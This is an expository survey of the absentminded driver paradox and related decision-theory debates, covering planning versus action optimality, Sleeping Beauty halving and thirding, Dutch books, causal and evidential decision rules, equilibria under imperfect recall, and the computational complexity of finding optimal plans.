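Only p = 0, always exiting, is planning-optimal. But at an intersection, a driver who follows p = 1/2 expects 50/7 (about 7.14), more than the 7 expected by a driver who always exits. dadadarren asks why the driver should not then choose p = 1/2 on the road.

The answer attributed to Aumann is that the driver at each intersection is like a separate player in a coordination game. No player can choose an equilibrium alone, and because the driver is absentminded, the players can coordinate only before the trip starts. dadadarren finds this ad hoc, since people in a coordination game often settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff. He concludes that probabilities of being at one intersection rather than another are not valid at all.

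A less drastic answer is possible because 50/7 is an average over visits to intersections, not over trips. Take eight typical trips with p = 1/2. Four end at the first exit, two at the second, one at the third and one at the end of the road, so the total payoff is 4 × 7 + 0 + 22 + 2 = 52, or 6.5 per trip. These trips involve fourteen visits to intersections. Counting each trip's final payoff once per visit gives 28 + 0 + 66 + 6 = 100, because the last two trips pass three intersections each and count three times. Dividing 100 by 14 gives 50/7. This average can be used to compare two actions under the same plan, because the plan fixes how often the driver visits each intersection, but not to compare two plans, because the number of visits differs between them. A commenter on dadadarren's post notes that the average would be the right measure if a separate, selfish driver made the decision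 at each intersection and each of them received the payoff.

dadadarren's other complaint is harder to answer. The planning-optimal strategy is always among the action-optimal ones, and the driver is supposed to choose it whatever it seems to be worth on the road. So the action-stage calculation never changes the choice. For a lone agent who can randomise and remember the plan, action-optimality shows that following the plan is consistent with maximising expected payoff at each moment. It gives no help in finding the plan.

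### The other answers of 1997

The special issue contained several more proposals. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein sort them by whether there is a planning stage before play and by how much of their later behaviour agents control when they stop to think.

| Position | Planning before the trip | What the driver controls at an intersection | Stable probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
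| Piccione and Rubinstein's time consistency | Yes | All remaining moves | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | The present move | 2/3 |
| Itzhak Gilboa | No | The present move | 2/3, if both agents act alike |
| Pierpaolo Battigalli | Yes | The present move, and moves at places the plan would never reach | 2/3 |
| Joseph Halpern | Yes | All remaining moves, but only on first arrival | 2/3 |

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the way the problem is drawn. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, he holds that no information set should contain two nodes on the same path, and replaces the driver with two independent agents. Each is equally likely to be called on first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the payoff they share is

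2p₁ + 2p₂ − 3p₁p₂.

When both agents continue with the same probability p, this becomes 4p − 3p², the driver's original payoff. An agent is indifferent between its two actions only if the other continues with probability 2/3, so in the only equilibrium where both use the same probability, each follows the driver's best plan.

In another equilibrium, one agent always continues and the other always exits. Half the time the agent who continues is called first, and they get home for 4. The rest of the time they take the first exit for 0. The average is 2, but the driver can get at most 4/3, and Piccione and Rubinstein count this against Gilboa's game. The two agents can specialise because they have separate identities, whereas the driver is the same at both intersections and has no basis for acting differently. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anybody would think of the drive as a game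 between two selves, each "absolutely given" to the other, and they point out that under Gilboa's description the driver cannot, by definition, control a later move.

Gilboa's version has a practical advantage: nobody in it has to forget anything. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested it in the laboratory in 2002. In 2014, Vittoria Levati, Matthias Uhl and Ro'i Zultan published an experimental test of the driver paradox itself.

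In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) takes a middle position on how much the agent controls. The agent can change its present action and what it will do at information sets that the original plan would never reach. If it arrives at one of those, it can tell that it has left the plan and that new instructions apply. At an information set that the plan does reach, the agent sees nothing unusual and will assume that it has followed the plan all along.

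He illustrates this with a variant of the match-nature game. The agent can take 3 at once or play on. If it plays on, it sees chance move left or right with equal probability and can then leave with 2 or stay in. If it stays in, it forgets the move and has to choose left or right itself. It gets 5 for matching left, 6 for matching right and 0 for a mismatch. The best plan is to play on, leave after a left move, stay in after a right move and then choose right, for an average of 4. After seeing left, the agent would like to stay in and choose left for 5. But at the last information set it would believe that chance had moved right, as the plan implies, and would choose right.

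Battigalli thinks this is even clearer when a team is playing. If one member sees chance's move and another makes the final choice, staying in signals that chance moved right, and the member who sees a left move has no way to signal anything else. The idea of treating a team as one forgetful player is older than the work of Isbell or Thompson. Battigalli traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, which treats two bridge partners, who use a system of conventional signals, this way.

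Every planning-optimal strategy passes Battigalli's test, but some inferior strategies pass too. In his example, the agent could instead play on, stay in only after a left move and then choose left. This strategy is worth 3.5, and no permitted change improves it. The test is still somewhat stricter than action-optimality. Suppose the agent in the problem of two choices could remember its first move and planned to go left whatever happened. This plan is action-optimal, because Piccione and Rubinstein apply that condition only to information sets that the plan reaches. It fails Battigalli's test, because the agent could go right and also change its response to having gone right, which would give it the payoff of 2.

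Halpern lets the driver choose a new strategy for the whole remaining trip, but assumes that a driver who is reconsidering does so on first reaching the information set. The driver then evaluates every p as if from the first intersection and finds that 2/3 is best. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to make sense of. Perhaps drivers who want to change the plan can infer that they are at the first intersection, since they would have changed it at the first opportunity. But a driver who doesn't want to change the plan couldn't infer this, and might well be at the second.

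Barton Lipman describes another approach, in which the driver assumes that the strategy chosen at an intersection will apply there and at any later one. Only p = 4/9 is consistent with this assumption. Lipman also denies that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree.

Piccione and Rubinstein make the same objection to Aumann and colleagues. They find it plausible to assume that the driver controls only the present move, but see no compelling reason why this should be the only way to understand the problem. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what mysterious process leads a driver to think that a change of mind now is a single event that gives no evidence about what the driver will do later in identical circumstances.

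A driver who exits at one intersection for some reason would probably exit at the other for the same reason. Aumann and colleagues do not dispute that the driver will behave the same way at both, but they deny that the present move causes the other one, and they hold that only a move's causes and effects matter in evaluating it. The remaining dispute is whether a decision should be rated only by what it brings about or also by what it indicates, and the decision tree does not settle this. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitively appealing and consider neither universally valid. They agree with Ken Binmore, who expected the right approach to remain unclear until game theorists had satisfactory algorithmic models of the players.

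### Games with several players

With more than one player, the question of control affects whether a game has a solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and under perfect recall this guarantees that it also has one in behavioural strategies. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, show how absentmindedness removes the guarantee for behavioural strategies.

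In their example, a police officer is chasing the absentminded driver. The officer waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits, and a camera covers the second exit, so the driver is always caught there. The driver gets 1 for escaping and 0 for being caught, while the officer gets −1 and 0. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection and the officer waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver's payoff is

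p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any positive q, the graph of this payoff against p curves upwards, so randomising is always worse than the better of p = 0 and p = 1. If q = 0, the driver should exit. The driver would therefore have to use a pure strategy in equilibrium. But the officer would then know where to wait, and the driver would want to do the opposite, so no pair of behavioural strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

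Lambert and colleagues restore an equilibrium by limiting each player to one change of action at a time. In what they call a phantom strategy, a player departs from their usual behaviour at one node and follows it at every other node, including those in the same information set. The player cannot carry out such a strategy deliberately because they don't know which node play has reached, but they can calculate its expected payoff from their beliefs about the nodes. In the chase, neither player gains from such a departure when p = 2/(√5 + 1), about 0.62, and q = 1/√5, about 0.45. The driver then assigns probability 0.62 to being at the first intersection, and both actions have an expected payoff of 3/√5 − 1, about 0.34.

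Their main theorem is that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, even under a demanding version that allows for small mistakes by the players. They define four versions, each corresponding to a standard equilibrium concept, and show that each reduces to its standard counterpart under perfect recall. The existence proof relies on frequency beliefs, and they leave open whether existence can be proved without such beliefs.

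The chase also shows a drawback of this solution. Judged in advance, with the officer's strategy fixed, the driver's plan is worth about 0.38, while always continuing would be worth 0.45 and always exiting 0.55. Since the graph curves upwards, it is lowest where its slope is zero, so in this equilibrium the driver uses the worst possible p against this officer. In a decision problem with one agent, the planning-optimal strategy is always one of the action-optimal ones. In the chase, the driver's strategy is not planning-optimal in either of the two equilibria of single moves, because a driver planning the trip at the bar would do better against the officer by always continuing. In the other equilibrium, the driver always exits and the officer always waits at the first exit. The driver gets 0, and continuing once would not help, because the twin would then take the second exit, where the camera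 is.

Lambert and colleagues say their concepts suit games where players can foresee their future decisions but not control them, and are less relevant where players have more control. Halpern and Pass start from the opposite assumption, that players commit to whole strategies before the game begins. They want an ex ante version of sequential equilibrium, the standard concept that excludes empty threats by requiring players to act well even at information sets that play is not expected to reach. In their version, a player at an information set may consider only alternatives that respect the information structure. This rules out the tempting switch in the match-nature game, from stopping after a left move to continuing and guessing left.

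Halpern and Pass also change what the probabilities at an information set mean. Kreps and Wilson, who introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982, used the probability of being at a node, whereas Halpern and Pass use the probability of reaching it. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3. Halpern and Pass evaluate a change of strategy from the earliest nodes in the information set, which for the driver means only the first intersection. This is the calculation Halpern proposed in 1997, but the driver no longer has to hold the strange belief that this must be the first intersection. The driver works out in advance what will happen from the first arrival onwards, and p = 2/3 remains the best choice.

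Halpern and Pass also discuss an interim version, in which players may reconsider their strategies at each information set even if this breaks the information structure. They define it using a different but related game, in which switching strategies causes fewer problems.

Because Halpern and Pass let players draw a behavioural strategy by lottery before play, they can prove that every finite game has a perfect equilibrium, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975 to allow for small mistakes. In the police chase, the driver can toss a fair coin at the bar and either exit at every intersection or continue at every one, while the officer chooses between the two positions with equal probability. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and the driver escapes half the time, compared with 38 per cent in the better of the two equilibria of single moves. This requires the driver to remember the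 coin toss at every intersection, but not how many intersections have gone by.

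## Beliefs about where one is, and the decision rules that fit them

A driver who has planned p = 2/3 has a reason to change the plan on the road if the driver assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection, but not if that probability is 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein find both beliefs reasonable. Whether an agent can reach the planning-optimal choice by reasoning from its present position therefore depends on how it should form self-locating beliefs. Philosophers have argued about how to form such beliefs for more than twenty-five years, using the Sleeping Beauty problem.

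### Sleeping Beauty on the highway

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, by which time she has forgotten the first awakening. When she wakes, she cannot tell what day it is. How probable should she think heads is?

Thirders say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment a third of awakenings follow heads. Halfers say it should be 1/2, because Beauty already knew she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin when she does.

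Most philosophers cite a 2000 article by Adam Elga for the Sleeping Beauty problem, but Schwarz credits Piccione and Rubinstein with introducing it in 1997. One of their trees has the same structure. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and an agent who always continues visits an information set once after left and twice after right. Piccione and Rubinstein work out both sets of beliefs for this tree.

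The driver's problem also has this structure when p = 1/2, because a fair coin tossed at the first intersection determines whether the driver reaches one intersection or two.

| Way of forming the belief | First intersection, about to exit | First intersection, about to continue | Second intersection | Total for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency of visits (thirding) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
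| By dividing each path's probability among its visits (halving) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Piccione and Rubinstein call the belief in the lower row Z-consistent. For any p, it gives the first intersection a probability of (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2, whereas a belief based on frequencies gives it 1/(1 + p).

### What the trip is worth on arrival

The plan's value appears to rise from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 at an intersection, which Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern call the "expectation paradox". They analyse it by assigning a probability to each pair of a complete path and one of the driver's visits on that path. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern compare two ways of assigning these probabilities, which correspond to halving and thirding. For p = 2/3 the results are as follows.

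| End of the trip | Payoff | At the bar | At an intersection, halving | At an intersection, thirding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home | 4 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/5 |

A thirder who arrives at an intersection lowers the probability of disaster from 1/3 to 1/5, even though the arrival was certain. This happens because trips that avoid the disastrous area are longer and include more visits to intersections. A halfer's probabilities for the three endings stay the same. In *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, Grove and Halpern (1997) object to the calculation that produces the original paradox. They argue that a game's expected value is not well defined for an absentminded player in the middle of it.

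A thirder who refuses 4/3 to give up the trip loses nothing on average, because the trip is worth 4/3. Suppose instead that the driver is offered 1.5 at every intersection. A thirder refuses each time because they expect 8/5 from the trip, and they average 4/3. A driver who accepted at the first intersection would get 1.5 for certain.

### A money pump and a way out of it

This seems to favour halving, but Piccione and Rubinstein show that a halfer can lose money too. Their tree has one visit after chance moves left and two after it moves right. At each visit, a halfer who always continues assigns probability 1/2 to chance having moved left, and is offered a bet that pays $1.10 if it did and costs $1 if it moved right. The halfer expects to gain ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But the offer comes twice after a right move, so the halfer wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the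 time, an average loss of $0.45. A thirder expects to lose $0.30 on each bet and declines.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a sort of money pump, though it makes the halfer lose only on average. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock turned the idea into a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the numbers. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 after tails. At each awakening she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 after heads. Both bets are fair by a halfer's probabilities. After heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

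Both schemes assume that Beauty judges each bet on its own, as a causal decision theorist would. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, building on work by Frank Arntzenius, pointed out that an evidential decision theorist would turn down Hitchcock's second bet. If she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she can expect to accept on the other day too, so she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20. The evidential halfer avoids the money pump for the same reason, because she compares $1.10 with $2.

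So whether a belief leads to good decisions depends on the decision rule the agent uses with it. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that thirding combined with causal decision theory and halving combined with evidential decision theory are both immune to Dutch books in problems like Beauty's. Anyone planning on Sunday multiplies what a choice earns per awakening by the number of awakenings. A causal thirder includes that number in the probabilities, and an evidential halfer includes it in the payoffs. A causal halfer leaves it out, and an evidential thirder includes it in both.

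*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives an example of both errors. At each awakening, Beauty presses Left or Right. Right pays 2 if the coin landed tails, and Left pays 3 if it landed heads. In a second version, Left pays 5.

| Who is judging | Right | Left, paying 3 | Left, paying 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner on Sunday | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal thirder | 1.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
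| Evidential halfer | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Causal halfer | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Evidential thirder | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

The planner prefers Right when Left pays 3, and prefers Left when Left pays 5. The causal thirder agrees in both versions, because there are 1.5 awakenings on average and so each of its values is two thirds of the planner's. The causal halfer wrongly presses Left in the first version, and the evidential thirder wrongly presses Right in the second.

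### The two pairs in a general game tree

Tewolde and colleagues state both combinations for any one-player game tree. Generalised thirding gives each node in an information set a probability equal to the chance of reaching that node divided by the expected number of visits to the set. The causal rule considers changing the action at the present visit only. A strategy that passes the test combining the two is called action-optimal, and every planning-optimal behavioural strategy is action-optimal.

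Generalised double halving assigns probabilities to whole paths. A path that enters the information set gets its ex ante probability divided by the probability of reaching the set at all, however often the path returns there. The evidential rule supposes that the agent uses the new behaviour at every visit to the set:

value of behaviour = Σ over paths z that enter the set of (P(z) under the new behaviour / probability of reaching the set) × (payoff at z).

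The driver is certain to reach an intersection, so the divisor is 1 and the value of continuing with probability p is 4p − 3p², the same as at the bar. The driver therefore chooses p = 2/3.

The planning-optimal strategy always passes this test as well. The agent's behaviour at an information set affects neither the probability of reaching the set for the first time nor the paths that miss it. So if behaviour outside the set is fixed, the ex ante payoff is a constant plus the probability of reaching the set times the value above. If some new behaviour at the set raised that value, it would also raise the ex ante payoff, and the original plan would not have been optimal.

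This argument does not depend on small changes, so it also applies to a driver without a coin. This driver values continuing everywhere at 1 and exiting everywhere at 0, and so keeps to the plan of continuing. The causal thirder had no stable plan without a coin.

Tewolde and colleagues credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with showing that every planning-optimal strategy is stable under the evidential pair, and that every strategy stable under the evidential pair is also stable under the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. Refusing 1.5 at every intersection is stable for the causal thirder, but the evidential halfer compares 1.5 with 4/3 and accepts. In the game of two forgotten choices, "left, left" is stable under both pairs even though "right, right" pays twice as much. The evidential rule coordinates choices across visits to one information set, but not across different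 sets.

Crossing the pairs moves the driver away from 2/3 in opposite directions. An evidential thirder lets the belief move with the choice and continues with probability 0.53. A causal halfer whose twin continues with probability p values exiting at 2p and continuing at

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2.

These are equal only at p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. The causal halfer gives the first intersection a higher probability than the frequency of visits justifies, and so continues too often.

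| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 per trip | p ≈ 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Evidential rule | p ≈ 0.53, worth 1.28 | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 |

### What a choice is evidence for

Tewolde and colleagues let the evidential reasoner treat a choice as evidence only about visits to the same information set. Philosophers who hold evidential decision theory have no obvious reason to accept this limit, but Conitzer's Dutch book paper shows that without it they can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

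In his variant, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, three possibilities remain: a white Monday before a grey Tuesday, a white Monday before a black Tuesday, and a white Tuesday after a black Monday. Halfers and thirders should both assign each a probability of 1/3, because each contains exactly one white awakening.

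Before the experiment she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if that coin came up opposite. The causal reasoner values the second bet's return at ⅔ × 33 = 22 and declines. The evidential reasoner thinks that, since the two colours play the same role, accepting in a white room means accepting in a black room too. She expects to gain ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts. If the coin comes up grey, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the second. If it comes up opposite, she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 twice on the second. Either way she loses 2 overall.

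Conitzer explains that, from a causal thirder's point of view, the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that usually cancel. She counts an action's effects once for every similar situation, but she doesn't count those situations when forming her beliefs. The mistakes cancel only if the situations similar to hers are exactly the ones she can't distinguish from it. They don't cancel when the rooms are white and black, because Beauty's situations in the two rooms are similar but she can tell them apart.

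Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choices in black rooms. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty could even have a brain scan showing that the colour of the room plays no part in her decisions. The restriction does seem hard to justify as an account of evidence. But the theorem about the evidential pair doesn't hold without it, so part of the good behaviour of the game-theoretic version of evidential decision theory is stipulated.

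### Can good decisions show which belief is right?

In an additive game, each choice adds its own amount to the total and affects neither other choices' payoffs nor what Beauty later experiences. Conitzer proves that a causal decision theorist who is a thirder maximises the ex ante payoff in every such game. This supports the view that causal decision theorists should be thirders, but only for additive games.

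Outside that class, James Shaw describes a game in which he thinks thirders choose wrongly. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Always pressing Left pays 400 after heads and 100 after tails, an average of 250, while always pressing Right pays 200. But after tails, pressing Right on just one of the later days raises the payoff from 100 to 200. A causal thirder who expects to do the same thing on all the other days therefore presses Right every time.

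Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin at all. Beauty wakes three times and gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she does so once, nothing if twice and 100 if three times. If she expects to press the same button on the other two days, pressing Right today earns 100 more whichever button that is. She ends up with 100 instead of 200, although nobody disputes what she should believe about the day. Her trouble is coordination. (If she can randomise, the best plan is to press Right with probability about 0.15, which is worth about 221, and a causal reasoner has no reason to depart from it.)

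He then adds a coin that leads to this game 99% of the time and otherwise to one that pays 100 for each Left. If Beauty got the odds backwards, she would press Left every time and earn more, even though her belief would be wrong.

### Two dissenting accounts

Schwarz blames the driver's paradox on thirding and resolves it by combining halving with the evidential rule. He has to change the probabilities of the coin tosses as well as the intersections to recover 4p − 3p². A halfer who supposes that this is the first intersection must assign probability p/(2 − p), rather than p, to continuing there. With a fair coin that is 1/3 rather than 1/2, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet.

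This is the least attractive part of the position. David Lewis, the best-known halfer, accepted its counterpart in Beauty's case. Double halfers avoid it by keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday, but they have to give up the ordinary rule for revising probabilities on new information.

Schwarz also tries to extend his solution to causal decision theory. He suggests that the coin the driver would choose "at any intersection" depends on the present choice, because that includes the present intersection. The draft leaves this unfinished. It also mistakenly claims that Aumann and colleagues' test has no solution if the first exit is worth 1 instead of 0. In that case the best plan is p = 1/2, and exiting and continuing are both worth 2 to a thirder who follows it, so the plan passes the test.

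Philosophers still disagree about halving. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends it against Hitchcock's Dutch book by rejecting causal decision theory for Beauty's problem. Schwarz (2025) asks how an agent certain to lose information should update so that its new beliefs are as accurate as possible. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that this approach does not save Lewis's position. In his own argument, Beauty dreams before she wakes. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 while dreaming, then lowers it when she learns that someone has woken her today.

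Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea object to how all these calculations divide up the possibilities. "At the first intersection" and "at the second intersection" are not mutually exclusive, because a single trip can include both. Milano and Perea offer two replacements for this division.

In one of them, the driver may be absentminded at neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both, and does not know which. A driver who is absentminded at an exit drives past it whatever the plan. Continuing always pays 1. Planning to leave pays 4 if the driver is absentminded only at the first exit, 1 if at both, and 0 otherwise. Noticing an exit rules out absentmindedness at both, but the two plans pay the same in that case, so the better plan stays the same and planning no longer conflicts with acting. Milano and Perea acknowledge that this reformulates the original problem, in which the driver notices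 every exit and forgets it afterwards.

Their other proposal keeps the original story and pairs each of the three possible trips with two moments. At the second moment, a driver who took the first exit is already on the wrong road. Seeing an intersection rules out that possibility, so the driver does learn something. If both moments are equally likely on every trip, updating on this gives p ≈ 0.53. Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is best at the bar and 0.53 on the road, and conclude that the driver cannot rationally commit to either in advance. They add that a driver who updates in any other way is open to a Dutch book.

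That last argument does not support 0.53. In the Dutch book, the driver judges each bet separately, with no control over the bet at the other intersection. Choosing p, however, changes the driver's behaviour at both intersections together. The Dutch book therefore supports thirding for a driver who reasons causally about bets, but that driver would stay at 2/3 if they also reasoned causally about exits.

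### Choosing without a location

At the bar, the driver calculates p = 2/3 from the probabilities and payoffs of the three possible trips. The calculation doesn't use a probability of being at the first intersection, so halfers and thirders get the same answer. In *De se belief and rational choice*, Shaw similarly concludes from Beauty's case that rational choice is sometimes independent of such beliefs. Not needing them is an advantage of ex ante choice. Both successful pairs need a belief and a rule that match, and the reason to accept either pair is that it agrees with the plan, so an agent that already accepts the plan as its standard gains nothing by using them.

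But the standard is open to question. Conitzer observes that a halfer might stop caring about the ex ante payoff after waking and instead maximise expected payoff under her present beliefs. He also imagines a Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few minutes. She wants to know what day it is for its own sake, and the total payoff over the whole experiment does not measure what she wants. Some writers put belief first even for more patient agents. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining evidential decision theory with updating on one's own location, despite the Dutch books and the charge of double counting. On that view, a bad result in a betting game is no reason to change one's belief about where one is.

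An agent that still wants what it wanted at the start loses nothing by choosing a policy without self-locating probabilities. But this doesn't answer Beauty's original question, because she can wake with no decision to make and still wonder whether the coin landed heads.

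## Planning and acting as problems of optimisation

The ex ante payoff of the absentminded driver's plan is 4p − 3p², so finding the best plan means finding the highest point of a curve. Every finite one-player tree has a polynomial payoff function. This makes it possible to compare planning in advance with choosing at the moment of action, and to measure how hard each is.

### From a tree to a polynomial and back

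The ex ante payoff is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, because each leaf adds a fixed number times a product of those probabilities. The polynomial's degree is at most the largest number of choices the agent makes on any one path.

Conversely, *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* shows how to turn any polynomial into a one-player game tree. Chance first picks one of the polynomial's k terms, each with probability 1/k. The agent then makes one choice for every factor in that term, so x² requires two choices. All choices for the same variable lie in one information set, and the variable is the probability of continuing there. The agent gets 0 if it stops and k times the term's coefficient if it continues to the end.

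*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates the recipe with the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1.

| Chance picks (probability 1/2 each) | Choices the agent faces, in order | Payoff for going on every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2x²y | x, x, y | 4 |
| −3xyz | x, y, z | −6 |

The expected payoff is ½·4·x²y − ½·6·xyz, which equals the original polynomial. The information set for x contains three nodes, two of them on the same path, so the agent is absentminded there. The best plan is to go on at x and y and stop at z, which gives an expected payoff of 2.

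Different trees can share a polynomial. Applying the recipe to 4p − 3p² gives a tree that begins with a fair coin toss. After heads, the agent makes one choice and gets 8 for going on. After tails, it makes two choices and loses 6 if it goes on both times. This tree has no exits or home, but the best plan is still p = 2/3. A causal thirder in this tree finds that going on is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p/2) more than stopping, and this difference is zero at the same p.

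### What each rule looks for

The possible strategies are like positions on a map, where the height of the ground is the ex ante payoff. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues matched each of the three standards for a strategy to a type of point on this map.

A planning-optimal strategy is a global maximum, the highest point anywhere.

A strategy satisfies a causal decision theorist who is a thirder exactly when it meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions of optimisation. The slope for an action is the rate at which the payoff rises as the action becomes more probable. Under the KKT conditions, all the actions that the agent uses at an information set have the same slope, and no unused action has a larger one. An action's slope is proportional to its value at the moment of acting, so the actions with the largest slope also have the highest value.

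An evidential decision theorist who is a double halver applies a stricter test. The action probabilities at a given information set, chosen together, must be the best possible while behaviour at the other information sets stays fixed. Tewolde and colleagues compare this test to a game in which a separate player controls each information set and all the players receive the same payoff.

One of their examples separates the three standards. The agent chooses L, C or R at an information set that it may visit twice, and X or Y at another. If each letter stands for the probability of that action, the payoff is

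U = 5·L·R·X + R·Y.

| Strategy | Ex ante payoff | Passes the causal test | Passes the evidential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C; X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always R; Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each; X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last strategy is planning-optimal. "Always C" passes the causal test because earning 5 takes one L and one R, and a single change of action provides only one. All the slopes of the expected payoff are zero there, but the payoff rises if the agent moves towards L and R together, so the point is not even a local maximum. The evidential reasoner rejects "always C" because using the even mixture at both visits yields 1.25. But the same reasoner accepts "always R; Y", because improving on it requires changing behaviour at both information sets.

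### How hard it is to find the best plan

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that, with perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. They also showed that forgetting makes the task NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

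Tewolde and colleagues give a proof that shows how forgetting makes it hard to find the best plan. It uses a standard NP-complete problem, which starts with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the statements A, B, C and so on meets every condition. In the matching game, chance picks one condition and the agent declares, one after another, whether each of the three statements in it is true. The agent gets 1 if its answers meet the condition. It sees only the current statement and forgets the earlier ones, so it has to treat a statement the same way in every condition. A plan worth 1 therefore exists exactly when some assignment meets every condition. An agent that remembered the earlier statements could adjust its last answer to them.

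This tree has no absentmindedness, but with absentmindedness a single information set is enough to make the problem hard. Suppose an agent must twice name a member of a group, without knowing whether it has already named anyone, and gets 1 if it names two different people who know each other. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965 implies that it is best to choose with equal probability among the members of the largest subgroup in which everyone knows everyone else. If that subgroup has k members, this plan has an expected payoff of 1 − 1/k. We can therefore calculate k from the best payoff, and computing k is NP-hard.

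Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard. The 2023 paper rules out a general method that gets within any chosen margin of the best payoff in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the inverse of the margin, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be the same. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) that the problem can be hard even when the margin is fixed. With payoffs between 0 and 1, and any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a target payoff or every plan falls short of it by that margin.

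The weaker standards are easier to meet, as the 2024 paper's results for a single agent show.

| What the agent needs to find | To moderate precision | To very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A strategy that passes the evidential test | Polynomial time, if the number of actions per information set is bounded | PLS-complete, under the same condition |
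| A strategy that passes the causal test | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution, which local improvement eventually finds, though it may take an enormous number of steps. CLS, for Continuous Local Search, covers smooth problems of the kind gradient descent solves, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller than PLS. If a problem is complete for one of these classes, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in that class.

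The instruction to follow the best plan therefore determines a payoff, but an agent may be unable to carry it out in any reasonable time. The calculation is just as hard at the bar, so the difficulty does not come from temptation on the road. Updateless decision theory's rule has the same difficulty in trees of this kind. The agent can find a strategy in which it has no reason to change any single action, but such a strategy can be worse than the best plan by any amount.

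At the end of the 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is therefore more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It does let an agent check a strategy quickly by comparing pure actions, whereas nobody knows a simple check for the evidential test when the agent is absentminded. But the causal test is easier to pass partly because it accepts more strategies, including "always C", which has a payoff of 0.

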